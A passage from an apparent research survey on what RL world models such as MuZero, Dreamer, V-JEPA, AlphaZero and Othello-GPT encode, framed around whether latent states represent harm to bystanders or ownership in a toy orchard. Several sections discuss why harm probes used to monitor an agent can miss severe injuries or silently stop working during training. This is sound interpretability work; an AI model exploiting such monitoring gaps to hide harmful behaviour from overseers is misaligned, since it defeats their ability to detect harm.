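This is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the state $S'$ where the agent lands, when $\pi$ picks the action $A$. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

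$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that qualify. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues study a looser condition in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). The model only has to give each policy $\pi$ in a set $\Pi$ its correct long-run value, $\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi$. If the condition holds for every policy, planning in the model yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. Yet many models can satisfy it. Suppose the state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. The model can then give $y$ any dynamics and still satisfy the condition.

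Now let $y$ be whether a bystander is injured, and $x$ everything else. Our agent picks one apple per step for 1 point each, with $\gamma = 0.9$, so its value is $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ whether or not the bystander is injured. A model that uses a single state for both situations predicts every reward and value correctly, so training on rewards and values does not penalize it for merging them.

This holds only for policies that ignore the injury. A policy that stops picking to help the injured earns less when someone is hurt, so a merged model can't estimate that policy's values correctly. But an agent rewarded only for apples has little reason to follow such a policy, so its training data may contain few examples of this behavior.

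The result changes if the bystander can retaliate. Suppose an injured bystander hits back at the next step with probability 0.5, which costs our agent 4 points. The agent's value falls to $10 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 8.2$. If both situations are equally common, a merged model does best by predicting 9.1 for each, and its squared error is 0.81 every time. Training can remove that error by separating the two. However, what the model then needs to encode is danger to our agent, which isn't the same as harm to the bystander:

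| Bystander | Value to our agent |
|---|---|
| Unhurt and peaceful | 10 |
| Hurt and able to retaliate | 8.2 |
| Hurt too badly to retaliate | 10 |
| Unhurt but equally likely to attack | 8.2 |

A value-equivalent model may represent the worst injury the same way as no injury. A probe trained on mild injuries could score well by detecting danger rather than the injury itself, and then miss severe injuries.

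If the agents competed for apples, the values would change again, because a badly hurt neighbour would pick fewer and leave more for our agent. The same reasoning suggests that training is more likely to preserve information about depletion than about harm, because an empty orchard lowers the agent's own future rewards, though the discount factor limits how far ahead this matters. Ownership would matter to a value-equivalent model only if it affected the agent's rewards, for example because owners defend their baskets.

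### What MuZero's latent states contain

A value-equivalent model can discard facts but doesn't have to, so we have to look at trained models to see what they keep. MuZero encodes an observation, unrolls its dynamics network for several steps and fits the predicted rewards, values and policies to real rewards and search results. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, minimising this kind of loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence.

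De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, a simple driving task whose state is a position and a velocity. They gave it a latent state of four numbers and projected these onto three dimensions. The plots largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although no term in the loss refers to either. Training had warped the grid, with low-value states at one end and high-value states at the other. Since position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches its goal, the experiment can't show what happens to a fact with no bearing on value.

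They also traced one successful run through the latent space twice, first by encoding every real observation, then by encoding only the first and imagining the rest. The two paths should have coincided but ran through different regions. A probe fitted to encoded states could therefore fail on imagined states even when those states contain the information. An extra loss that pulled imagined states towards encoded ones brought the paths closer and sped up learning in MountainCar, but it didn't help in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

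MuZero doesn't fully achieve value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even when the agent's own policy chose the actions.

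Errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. MuZero normally uses a learned policy to steer its search towards promising actions. When He and colleagues replaced this policy with a uniform one and estimated values by random play inside the model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. An agent that never rams anyone may therefore have a poor model of what ramming does. Vakalis (2026) points out in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* that a model can also predict rewards and values well even when its imagined states contain errors.

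In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. They tested it on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded stones matched the real boards on familiar positions. In the Atari games, the decoder left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the moving objects in Ms. Pacman. The pictures got worse as the dynamics network predicted further ahead, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

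The latent state in Breakout probably held some information about where the ball was, since the agent could hardly have scored about 359 points without it. The decoder may have left the ball out because it fills so few pixels. A probe for the ball's position would have been a more direct test. The decoder's loss also shaped the latent states during training, so they may contain more visual detail than an ordinary MuZero's.

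In Gomoku, MuZero's value predictions stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game had ended, while the decoded boards blurred. Guei and colleagues explain that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because its search averages many predicted values, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search used thousands of simulations.

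In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) trained Dreamer's RSSM to predict rewards, values, episode endings and the agent's past actions. A separate decoder learned to draw the scene from the latent state without altering it. The decoder still produced accurate pictures 59 steps into an imagined rollout, so the latent state had kept much of the scene without being trained to reconstruct pixels. When unrelated videos played in the background, MuDreamer focused on the task while DreamerV3 focused on background details. For a model like MuDreamer, an injured bystander who never affects the task is much like part of the background.

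### Predicting future latent states

Joint-embedding models predict the next latent vector instead of the next frame. *Predictive Closure* (2026) explains that because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, the objective doesn't specify what the latent state should contain. The encoder can lower its loss by dropping information that is hard to predict, as long as it still satisfies the term that prevents collapse.

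Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested whether training preserves a feature that the agent can't control but needs for choosing actions, much as a driver needs the colour of a traffic light. With every reward-free predictive objective in the comparison, the feature could be decoded from the latent state at only about chance accuracy. This held from 16 latent dimensions to 1,024, so lack of capacity wasn't the cause. Adding reward labels to just 2% of the transitions recovered the feature.

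An injury that a third agent inflicts on a neighbour is also outside our agent's control. But reward labels only help the world model retain facts that the reward depends on, so rewarding our agent for apples wouldn't make the model retain an injury that has no effect on that reward.

An encoder trained on reward can keep information that one trained on prediction loses, and vice versa. A 2026 audit, *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, used a simulated aircraft engine with two hidden quantities. One is wear, which builds up slowly. The other is fouling, the dust and deposits that mask the wear until the agent's maintenance clears them. An encoder trained on reward with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, tracked the fouling and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict latent states recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling.

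By analogy, latent prediction might keep information about an orchard's slow decline and discard information about a sudden collision, although nobody seems to have tested this. The audit's remedy was to train the encoder on prediction, freeze it, and then train a policy on top of it. This method matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and improved the recovery of wear.

Task performance is a poor guide to what a world model's latent state contains. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced Dreamer's reconstruction with latent prediction and matched its performance on Crafter, a survival game, but equal scores don't imply that the two models' latent states contain the same facts.

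### Do capable agents need a full world model?

There is a serious argument that capable agents can't afford to discard much. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then its policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

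$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose shaking a tree drops an apple with some unknown probability. We let the agent choose between two goals, one achieved if at most $k$ of its shakes drop an apple and the other if more than $k$ do. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so we can infer the probability from the value of $k$ at which it switches.

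For an optimal agent with $n = 51$ and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. The bound is larger relative to the true probability when events are rare. If a shove injures someone 1% of the time, the bound is 0.02, which allows a model in which shoves never injure anyone. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals.

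The theorem applies to injuries only if the agent's goals involve them. An agent that can reliably bring about or avoid a bystander's injury on request must have learned how injuries happen. An orchard agent with one fixed reward hasn't shown that it can do this. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about the environment, and *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives only a partial world model from competence at a restricted set of tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent isn't competent, one can construct a false model of the environment that fits its behaviour as well as the true one. Richens and colleagues themselves prove that the policy of an agent that optimises only for the next step need not reveal anything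 about the transition probabilities.

This fits well with value equivalence. A model that has to be value equivalent for only a few policies and functions can ignore most of the world, but a wide enough range of goals determines its dynamics. The disagreement is mostly about how general a given agent is.

Even for a general agent, the theorem doesn't establish what a probe would find. The proof recovers the rules of the environment, which a network can store in its weights, while a probe is used to find current facts about the environment in the latent state. The original proof also assumes that the agent observes everything, so it doesn't address what the agent must remember. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives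 conditions under which such agents need a memory that distinguishes between situations.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* also finds that an agent's competent behaviour reveals the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals. We could learn from its behaviour how often ramming injures a neighbour, but not whether a particular injured neighbour would have been injured anyway, which the counterfactual definition of harm requires us to know.

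## What has been decoded from world models?

Researchers have mostly probed world models for things a simulator already tracks, such as walls, balls and paddles. None of the experiments below used harm, depletion or ownership as a label, but some probed for properties close to the base facts. They also show how much the meaning of a decoding score depends on the baseline.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early probing benchmark for Atari games. Its labels come from the console's working memory, so researchers can look up the ball's position or the score instead of annotating frames by hand. But the Atari tasks are a poor model for ownership because they require almost no memory, as Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) point out in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*.

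### Walls and objects out of view

Pasukonis and colleagues built the Memory Maze benchmark to fill this gap, and its results remain some of the best evidence that an RSSM can retain information about objects that are out of view. Each episode takes place in a new random maze with three to six coloured objects. The agent sees only the view ahead, and the border of the image shows which colour to look for next. Touching the right object earns 1 point and brings up a new target. The walls and objects stay in place throughout the episode, so an agent that remembers the layout can take the shortest path to each target.

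For the probing experiments, Pasukonis and colleagues trained the world model on 29,000 recordings, each 1,000 steps long, of an agent that a scripted planner steered to random points in the maze. They then froze the model and trained a probe to predict either the floor plan or the position of each object relative to the agent. The probe was an MLP with four hidden layers, since a linear probe did badly. They also gave the probe the agent's true position and heading, because the model has no information about where the agent is on the map's grid. They scored only the second half of each recording, by which time a model with perfect memory could have predicted everything correctly.

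| Input to the probe | Walls, small maze | Walls, large maze | Object error, small maze | Object error, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Encoding of the current frame | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM, ordinary training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| RSSM, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Network trained on the labels | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

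The walls columns give the share of map squares that the probe got right, and the object columns give mean squared error. In ordinary training, the RSSM starts each 48-step sequence with a blank state. In the "carried over" version, it starts with the previous sequence's final state, which makes retaining information for a long time more useful.

The 94% accuracy is only a modest improvement on a constant guess, which gets 80.8% because most squares are the same from one small maze to the next. The fairest baseline is the current frame, which gets 84.1%. The better RSSM closes about 60% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. In the large maze it closes only about 8%, so its state holds hardly any information about the walls out of view. This is partly because the task is hard, since even a network trained directly on the labels got only 88.5%.

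Probes recovered the objects better than the walls. If we convert the errors to $R^2$ by comparing them with the constant guess, the RSSM scores 0.74 in the small maze and 0.48 in the large one, against 0.28 and 0.13 for the current frame. So in the large maze, the latent state contains a fair amount of information about distant objects but very little about distant walls.

Pasukonis and colleagues trained the same probe on an RSSM with random weights to check whether such a large probe could extract the information from a recurrent network that had not learned it. The probe barely beat the constant guess, so the information must have come from the RSSM's training.

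This is encouraging for ownership, because a probe for who filled a basket also needs information that is no longer in view. But walls and objects are easier to remember than events. A wall keeps coming back into view, and the model's loss is lower each time if it predicted the wall. Red fills a basket once, and this affects later frames only if somebody behaves differently because of it, for example if Red comes back to defend the apples. A fairer test for ownership would probe for an event that the agent saw once, several hundred steps earlier.

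Pasukonis and colleagues also let the object probe's loss train the world model. In 11-by-11 mazes, this raised the number of targets Dreamer found per episode from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as a human player's 44.3. In the largest mazes, the number rose from 5.6 to 14.7, still far below the human's 67.7. In the smallest mazes, Dreamer was already close to the maximum and barely improved. The RSSM could therefore store useful facts that ordinary training left out, and the agent could act on them.

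A designer could do the same in the orchard by adding a loss for predicting who filled each basket. That might be a good way to build an agent that keeps track of owners, but it wouldn't show whether world models learn about ownership by themselves, because the probe would be decoding information the designer had trained the model to represent.

IMPALA, a model-free agent, found 17.7 targets in the largest mazes, more than any version of Dreamer, though Dreamer did better in the smallest. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that a world model stores as much as it can about its surroundings, which may shorten its memory, while a model-free agent stores only what the task requires. If they are right, a world model is more likely to encode a fact that doesn't affect reward, such as who filled a basket, but may also lose it sooner.

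### Balls, paddles and scores

In Atari games nearly everything is on screen, so a probe's score has to be compared with the score it would get from the screen alone. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) made this comparison for IRIS and DIAMOND, using the Atari labels. One of the two games was Breakout, where the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game and fitted a ridge regression and a small MLP at every layer. The table gives the $R^2$ at the best layer in Breakout.

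| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

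We can learn almost nothing about world models from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, because a weighted sum of the raw pixels predicts both just as well. The paddle always moves along the same strip of the screen, and the score always appears in the same place. If our orchard game drew a health bar in a corner of the frame, a probe for health would probably succeed for the same reason. It therefore makes sense to run every probe on the observation first, and to give little weight to decoding a fact that a linear probe can already recover from it.

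The ball is more informative, since the linear probe fails on pixels but succeeds on both models. However, most of that success comes from encoding a single frame. IRIS's tokeniser, which turns a frame into tokens, already gives an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers that predict the future raise it by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the tokeniser handles where things are while the transformer handles how they change, but concedes that probes of single frames may miss what the transformer adds. In Pong, which has fewer objects on screen, the linear probe scored 0.97 for the ball on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND.

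The random-network baseline looks too weak. The network's input contains the paddle's position in an almost perfectly linear form, yet the probe does much worse than a constant guess. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, although a probe that had learned nothing would score about 0. Both results suggest that the probes were fitting noise in their training frames. If so, an untrained network may encode more information than the baseline implies. Zhang also doesn't say whether the cross-validation kept whole episodes together. For the ball, the gap between raw pixels and trained models is large enough that it is probably real despite these problems, but its exact size is uncertain.

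Other studies also focus on physical quantities. For example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded positions more accurately than velocities from DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel in simple control tasks.

A latent state can also keep useless information while losing useful information. In the test world from the StarWM paper, a coloured object jumps to a random position at every step, so its position doesn't help predict anything. The agent's actions control its colour, shape and size. Zhang and colleagues found that DreamerV3 encoded the position almost exactly just after receiving a frame, but after 15 imagined steps the probe could no longer recover the shape reliably. Their own model, which restricts reconstruction mostly to regions that look predictable or controllable, kept all three attributes and discarded most of the information about position. It did keep the position when the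 object followed a predictable path instead.

Predictability also affects what can be decoded in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several joint-embedding models so that each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. One of its tasks includes a second object that drifts on its own and occasionally teleports. MLP probes recovered the agent's position accurately at all four levels, but recovered the other object's position less accurately at each higher level. A prediction that reaches further ahead is more likely to span a teleport, so training puts less pressure on the higher levels to encode the object's position.

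That object is the closest thing in these experiments to a neighbour in the orchard, because it moves and our agent doesn't control it. If the same pattern holds in the orchard, a probe for injuries to neighbours should start at the lowest level of such a model, while the slow decline of the apple stock might remain detectable at every level. The pattern didn't hold in two tasks that involved moving blocks, where everything changes at similar speeds and the higher levels discarded little information.

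### Possible and impossible events

Harm is a judgment about an event, and no particular pixels correspond to it. The closest equivalent in the probing literature is testing whether a video shows something physically impossible. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both networks learn from videos with parts hidden. V-JEPA 2 predicts embeddings of the missing parts, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs their pixels. The experiments used only the networks' encoders, which don't select actions, so these are world models in a looser sense than Dreamer's.

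The videos come in matched pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible version, an object might vanish, turn from a cube into a cone, or reverse its path for no reason. The two versions differ at a single moment, so a probe can't succeed by reading colours or textures. In V-JEPA 2, a linear probe's accuracy stayed close to 50% in the early layers, jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a similar trend across several kinds of video model, with physical information weakest in the early layers. Probing only the first layer could have suggested that the network had no such information.

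Joseph and colleagues also made videos of a single rolling ball to see which physical quantities the network encodes. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from about the depth at which impossible events became detectable. The parts of the latent space that encode direction and impossibility are almost unrelated, with only 7% to 13% of one projecting onto the other, no more than chance would produce. This suggests that the network doesn't use the direction of motion to detect impossible events.

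Harm needs its own probe in the orchard, however well health and position can be decoded. Decoding these base facts doesn't show that a network represents harm, because it could encode every relevant quantity and never combine them. A network can also encode a high-level fact without building it from the quantities a person would use.

Even a direct probe may not generalise. *What, Where, and How* (2026) repeated the test on IntPhys 2, a newer set of videos with more varied scenes and subtler violations. Linear probes of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 performed at around chance at every layer, so the earlier success may depend on features of the easier videos. Similarly, a probe that detects harm when agents ram each other in an orchard might fail when they push each other into a river, and we would need to test it on both before calling it a harm probe.

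### Changing the latent state

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, a researcher can edit the latent state and see what the model then predicts. Zhang did this for IRIS in Breakout. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat{w}$ in the latent space, and the intervention adds a multiple of it to the hidden state in the middle of the transformer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

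Zhang then measured how much the edit changed the model's token predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. Larger edits (higher $\alpha$) changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every variable tested. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A bigger push in almost any direction would tend to change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The divergence also measures only how much the predictions changed, so it doesn't show whether a push along the "ball further right" direction made the model predict a ball further right or just scrambled the picture. The same problem affects Zhang's finding that pushes along the paddle's direction changed predictions about 16 times as much as pushes along the ball's. Zhang takes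 this to mean that the model relies more on the paddle, but the paddle is wider than the ball, so moving it changes more of the picture.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) sets a much stricter test. The world is a box in which two discs move and collide, and the world model is a recurrent network with 192 numbers in its hidden state. Liu and Chen edit this state once to represent a change in one disc's velocity, then run the model for 12 steps without new observations. They compare the result with a simulation in which the disc has the new velocity. To pass, an edit must produce the right trajectory, leave unrelated quantities unchanged, and do better than no edit, a random edit or an edit meant for a different target.

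Edits to velocity passed the checks for specificity, even when Liu and Chen restricted them to four dimensions of the hidden state, but edits to position failed. Zhang's measure could not have detected this failure. However, Liu and Chen trained their model partly on trajectories with altered velocities, so a world model trained only on ordinary experience might be harder to edit without changing other variables.

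Editing along a single direction may also be too small a change to have the intended effect. When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2, pushing along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees. Coordinated edits along all the directions they had found reduced the error to less than half a degree. If an injury were encoded in this way, pushing along one "harm" direction could have no visible effect even though the model used the information.

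*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, 2025) searched the network's parameters, instead of using a probe, for small circuits that store memories and act on them. Some of the circuits it found preserved full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Editing these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time, on average. This is good evidence that a small part of the network can control what the agent does with its memory, but it doesn't identify the remembered facts as a labelled probe would. Combining the two methods might show, for example, whether a memory of who filled a basket with apples affects whether the agent takes them.

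### Knowledge that behaviour doesn't reveal

An agent may also fail to act on information that its world model still has. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence. While the agent practised each new task, the world model kept training on stored experience from the earlier ones. By the end, the agent had lost much of its skill at one task, getting past a wall to reach a goal. It scored between 0.25 and 0.51 in the three runs, where 0.6 was a pass.

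Nijjer then tested what the world model had retained about that task, mostly using the model's own heads instead of new probes. One measure was how much more reward the model predicted at moments of success than at moments with no reward. After all four tasks, this difference was between 0.99 and 1.06 times its original size. The critic's values for old situations remained high, and the model still detected when an episode was over.

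Nijjer tested whether this was enough to act on by freezing the world model and retraining only the actor on imagined rollouts, with no new experience. Dreamer's usual way of training the actor failed in all three runs, but having the actor copy the best quarter of its own imagined attempts restored the skill in all three. The world model had therefore kept the information the actor needed, even while the agent was failing the task.

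By the same logic, an agent that injures its neighbours could still encode those injuries in its latent state, and we couldn't tell by watching it play. But Nijjer measured rewards, values and episode endings, all of which Dreamer trains its networks to predict. The experiment gives no reason to expect information that no head has to predict to be as durable. The durability also depended on replaying old experience. Without replay, later training completely overwrote the earlier task.

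The model's encoding of old situations also shifted during training. Heads that kept training alongside the world model adapted, while frozen heads got worse. A fitted probe is also frozen, so a harm probe could gradually stop working as the agent learns, even if the latent state still contains information about harm. Anyone using a probe to monitor an agent during training would have to keep refitting it and checking it against fresh labels.

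The table lists what these studies decoded and where their probes did worse.

| Study | Model | Probe | Decoded well | Decoded poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasukonis and colleagues | RSSM from DreamerV2 | MLP, four hidden layers | Walls and objects in the small maze | Walls in the large maze |
| Zhang | IRIS and DIAMOND | Linear and MLP | Paddle and score (also linear in raw pixels); ball in Pong | Ball's vertical position in Breakout |
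| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel | MLP | Positions | Velocities, when the model sees only images |
| Zhang and colleagues, on StarWM | DreamerV3 | MLP | Position just after a frame | Shape after 15 imagined steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, on H-JEPA | Four-level joint-embedding model | MLP | Agent's own position | Independent object's position, at higher levels |
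| Nijjer | DreamerV3 | Mostly the model's own heads | Rewards, values and endings of earlier tasks | Action preferences from a forgotten task |
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 | Linear and MLP | Speed; direction and impossible events in the middle layers | Direction and impossible events in the early layers |
| *What, Where, and How* | V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 | Linear | Camera motion | Impossible events in more varied scenes |

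## What has been found inside game-playing agents?

So far, researchers have mostly probed for quantities that a simulator stores directly, such as positions and speeds. Harm and ownership are more abstract because they must be computed from such quantities. Researchers have tested for comparably abstract facts, such as threats, captures and plans, mainly in networks that play board games or solve puzzles.

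Few of these networks are world models in the strict sense. AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, whereas MuZero learns them. Othello-GPT predicts moves but isn't trained to win, and the maze and Sokoban agents learn a policy without a separate model. Probing these networks can still show whether training on a narrow objective produces abstract representations, and how much a probe's success depends on the choice of label.

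### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, the expected result of the game. A tree search then uses both to pick a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network without the search.

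"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that turns the network's input into a number. "Has a bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. The paper takes many concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written scoring rules for things like king safety, and adds 116 new ones. Our labels for harm and ownership are functions too, but they may need a replay or a history as well as the current scene.

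Each of the network's 20 blocks outputs 16,384 numbers, so McGrath and colleagues used linear probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every block and for many snapshots of the network over a million training steps. As controls, they ran the same probes on the raw input and tried to predict random numbers. The raw-input control showed that some concepts were trivial, such as the number of pieces each player has, which a probe can read straight from the input.

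Many other concepts became easier to decode from about step 32,000, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Probes could hardly decode Stockfish's overall score for a position before step 16,000, but from step 64,000, probes of the blocks after the tenth predicted it with an $R^2$ above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

Some concepts were never more than barely decodable, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their bishop. Most of these concepts involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights is partly responsible, because there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece. The network may therefore encode more about pawns than these probes detected.

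### Threats as impending harm

Threats to pieces are the closest thing in chess to impending harm. The probes accurately decoded whether the opponent could capture the player's queen, and whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. The checkmate label describes a hypothetical situation, as a label for counterfactual harm would, so a linear probe's success in decoding it is encouraging. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, before any tree search.

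The probes did worse on Stockfish's general threat score, a sum of many kinds of threat, each weighted by how serious Stockfish's programmers thought it was. AlphaZero's network may detect the same threats but weight them differently. A probe for total harm in the orchard could fail for the same reason, if the label combines lost apples and lost health points in proportions the network doesn't use. Probing for each kind of harm separately would then make sense.

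The threat score was also easier to decode from early blocks than from late ones. The later blocks may have used the information and then discarded it, or encoded it nonlinearly. A researcher who probed only the last layer could have missed the threat score, as with impossible events in V-JEPA 2.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network has a greater need to account for it. In the orchard, a probe trained on "health fell" might similarly give false alarms just before a collision. These would count as errors but could indicate that the latent state encodes danger.

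The analogy with harm breaks down because an injury to a neighbour may make no difference to an orchard agent's reward, whereas losing a queen usually affects who wins. AlphaZero's training therefore strongly favours detecting threats to either player's queen. All the relevant pieces are also visible in chess, while the orchard is only partly visible to its agent.

These results are also purely correlational. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies a concept. Testing this by changing the position is difficult in chess. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check. The test is easier in the orchard, where we can reset a neighbour's health without changing anything else.

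A list of human concepts may also miss abstractions that a network has developed by itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for these in AlphaZero by extracting concepts without human labels and keeping those that were absent from human games but teachable to another AI agent. Four top grandmasters then studied puzzles that illustrated these concepts. An orchard agent might also group situations in ways that don't match our categories of harm and theft.

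### Whose disc is it?

Othello comes closer to ownership because a disc can change owners many times in a game. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player's new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, the trapped discs flip and become the player's.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, without the board or the colours of the discs. To encode whose disc is on a square, it has to combine a history with a rule, as our orchard agent would have to do to encode who owns a basket.

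The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then probed the network for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. MLP probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% for the random network. From this, they concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

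Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
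| Linear probe of a network with random weights | 37.0% |
| Most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| MLP probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

(The 37% looks too low to be a fair baseline. Always answering "empty" would have scored about 53% on Li and colleagues' data, and their own linear probes of a random network scored 73%.)

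To see why the labels matter so much, let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

$$b = m \cdot t$$

A black disc that nobody captures stays black, but its $m$ changes sign at every move. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. The same problem arose earlier with the apple that changes hands. The probe can still identify empty squares. If it identified them perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about $53\% + 47\%/2 = 76.5\%$, which is close to the 75% in the table.

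An MLP probe can do the multiplication itself, and Nanda speculates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that this is how the earlier probes succeeded. In support of this, a linear probe fitted only to one player's turns was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once its answers were reversed.

### Does the network use the board?

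Both groups tested this by editing the network's activations so that a probe would decode a different board, usually with one disc's colour changed. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. If that board had $N$ legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions and added the number of legal moves missing from them.

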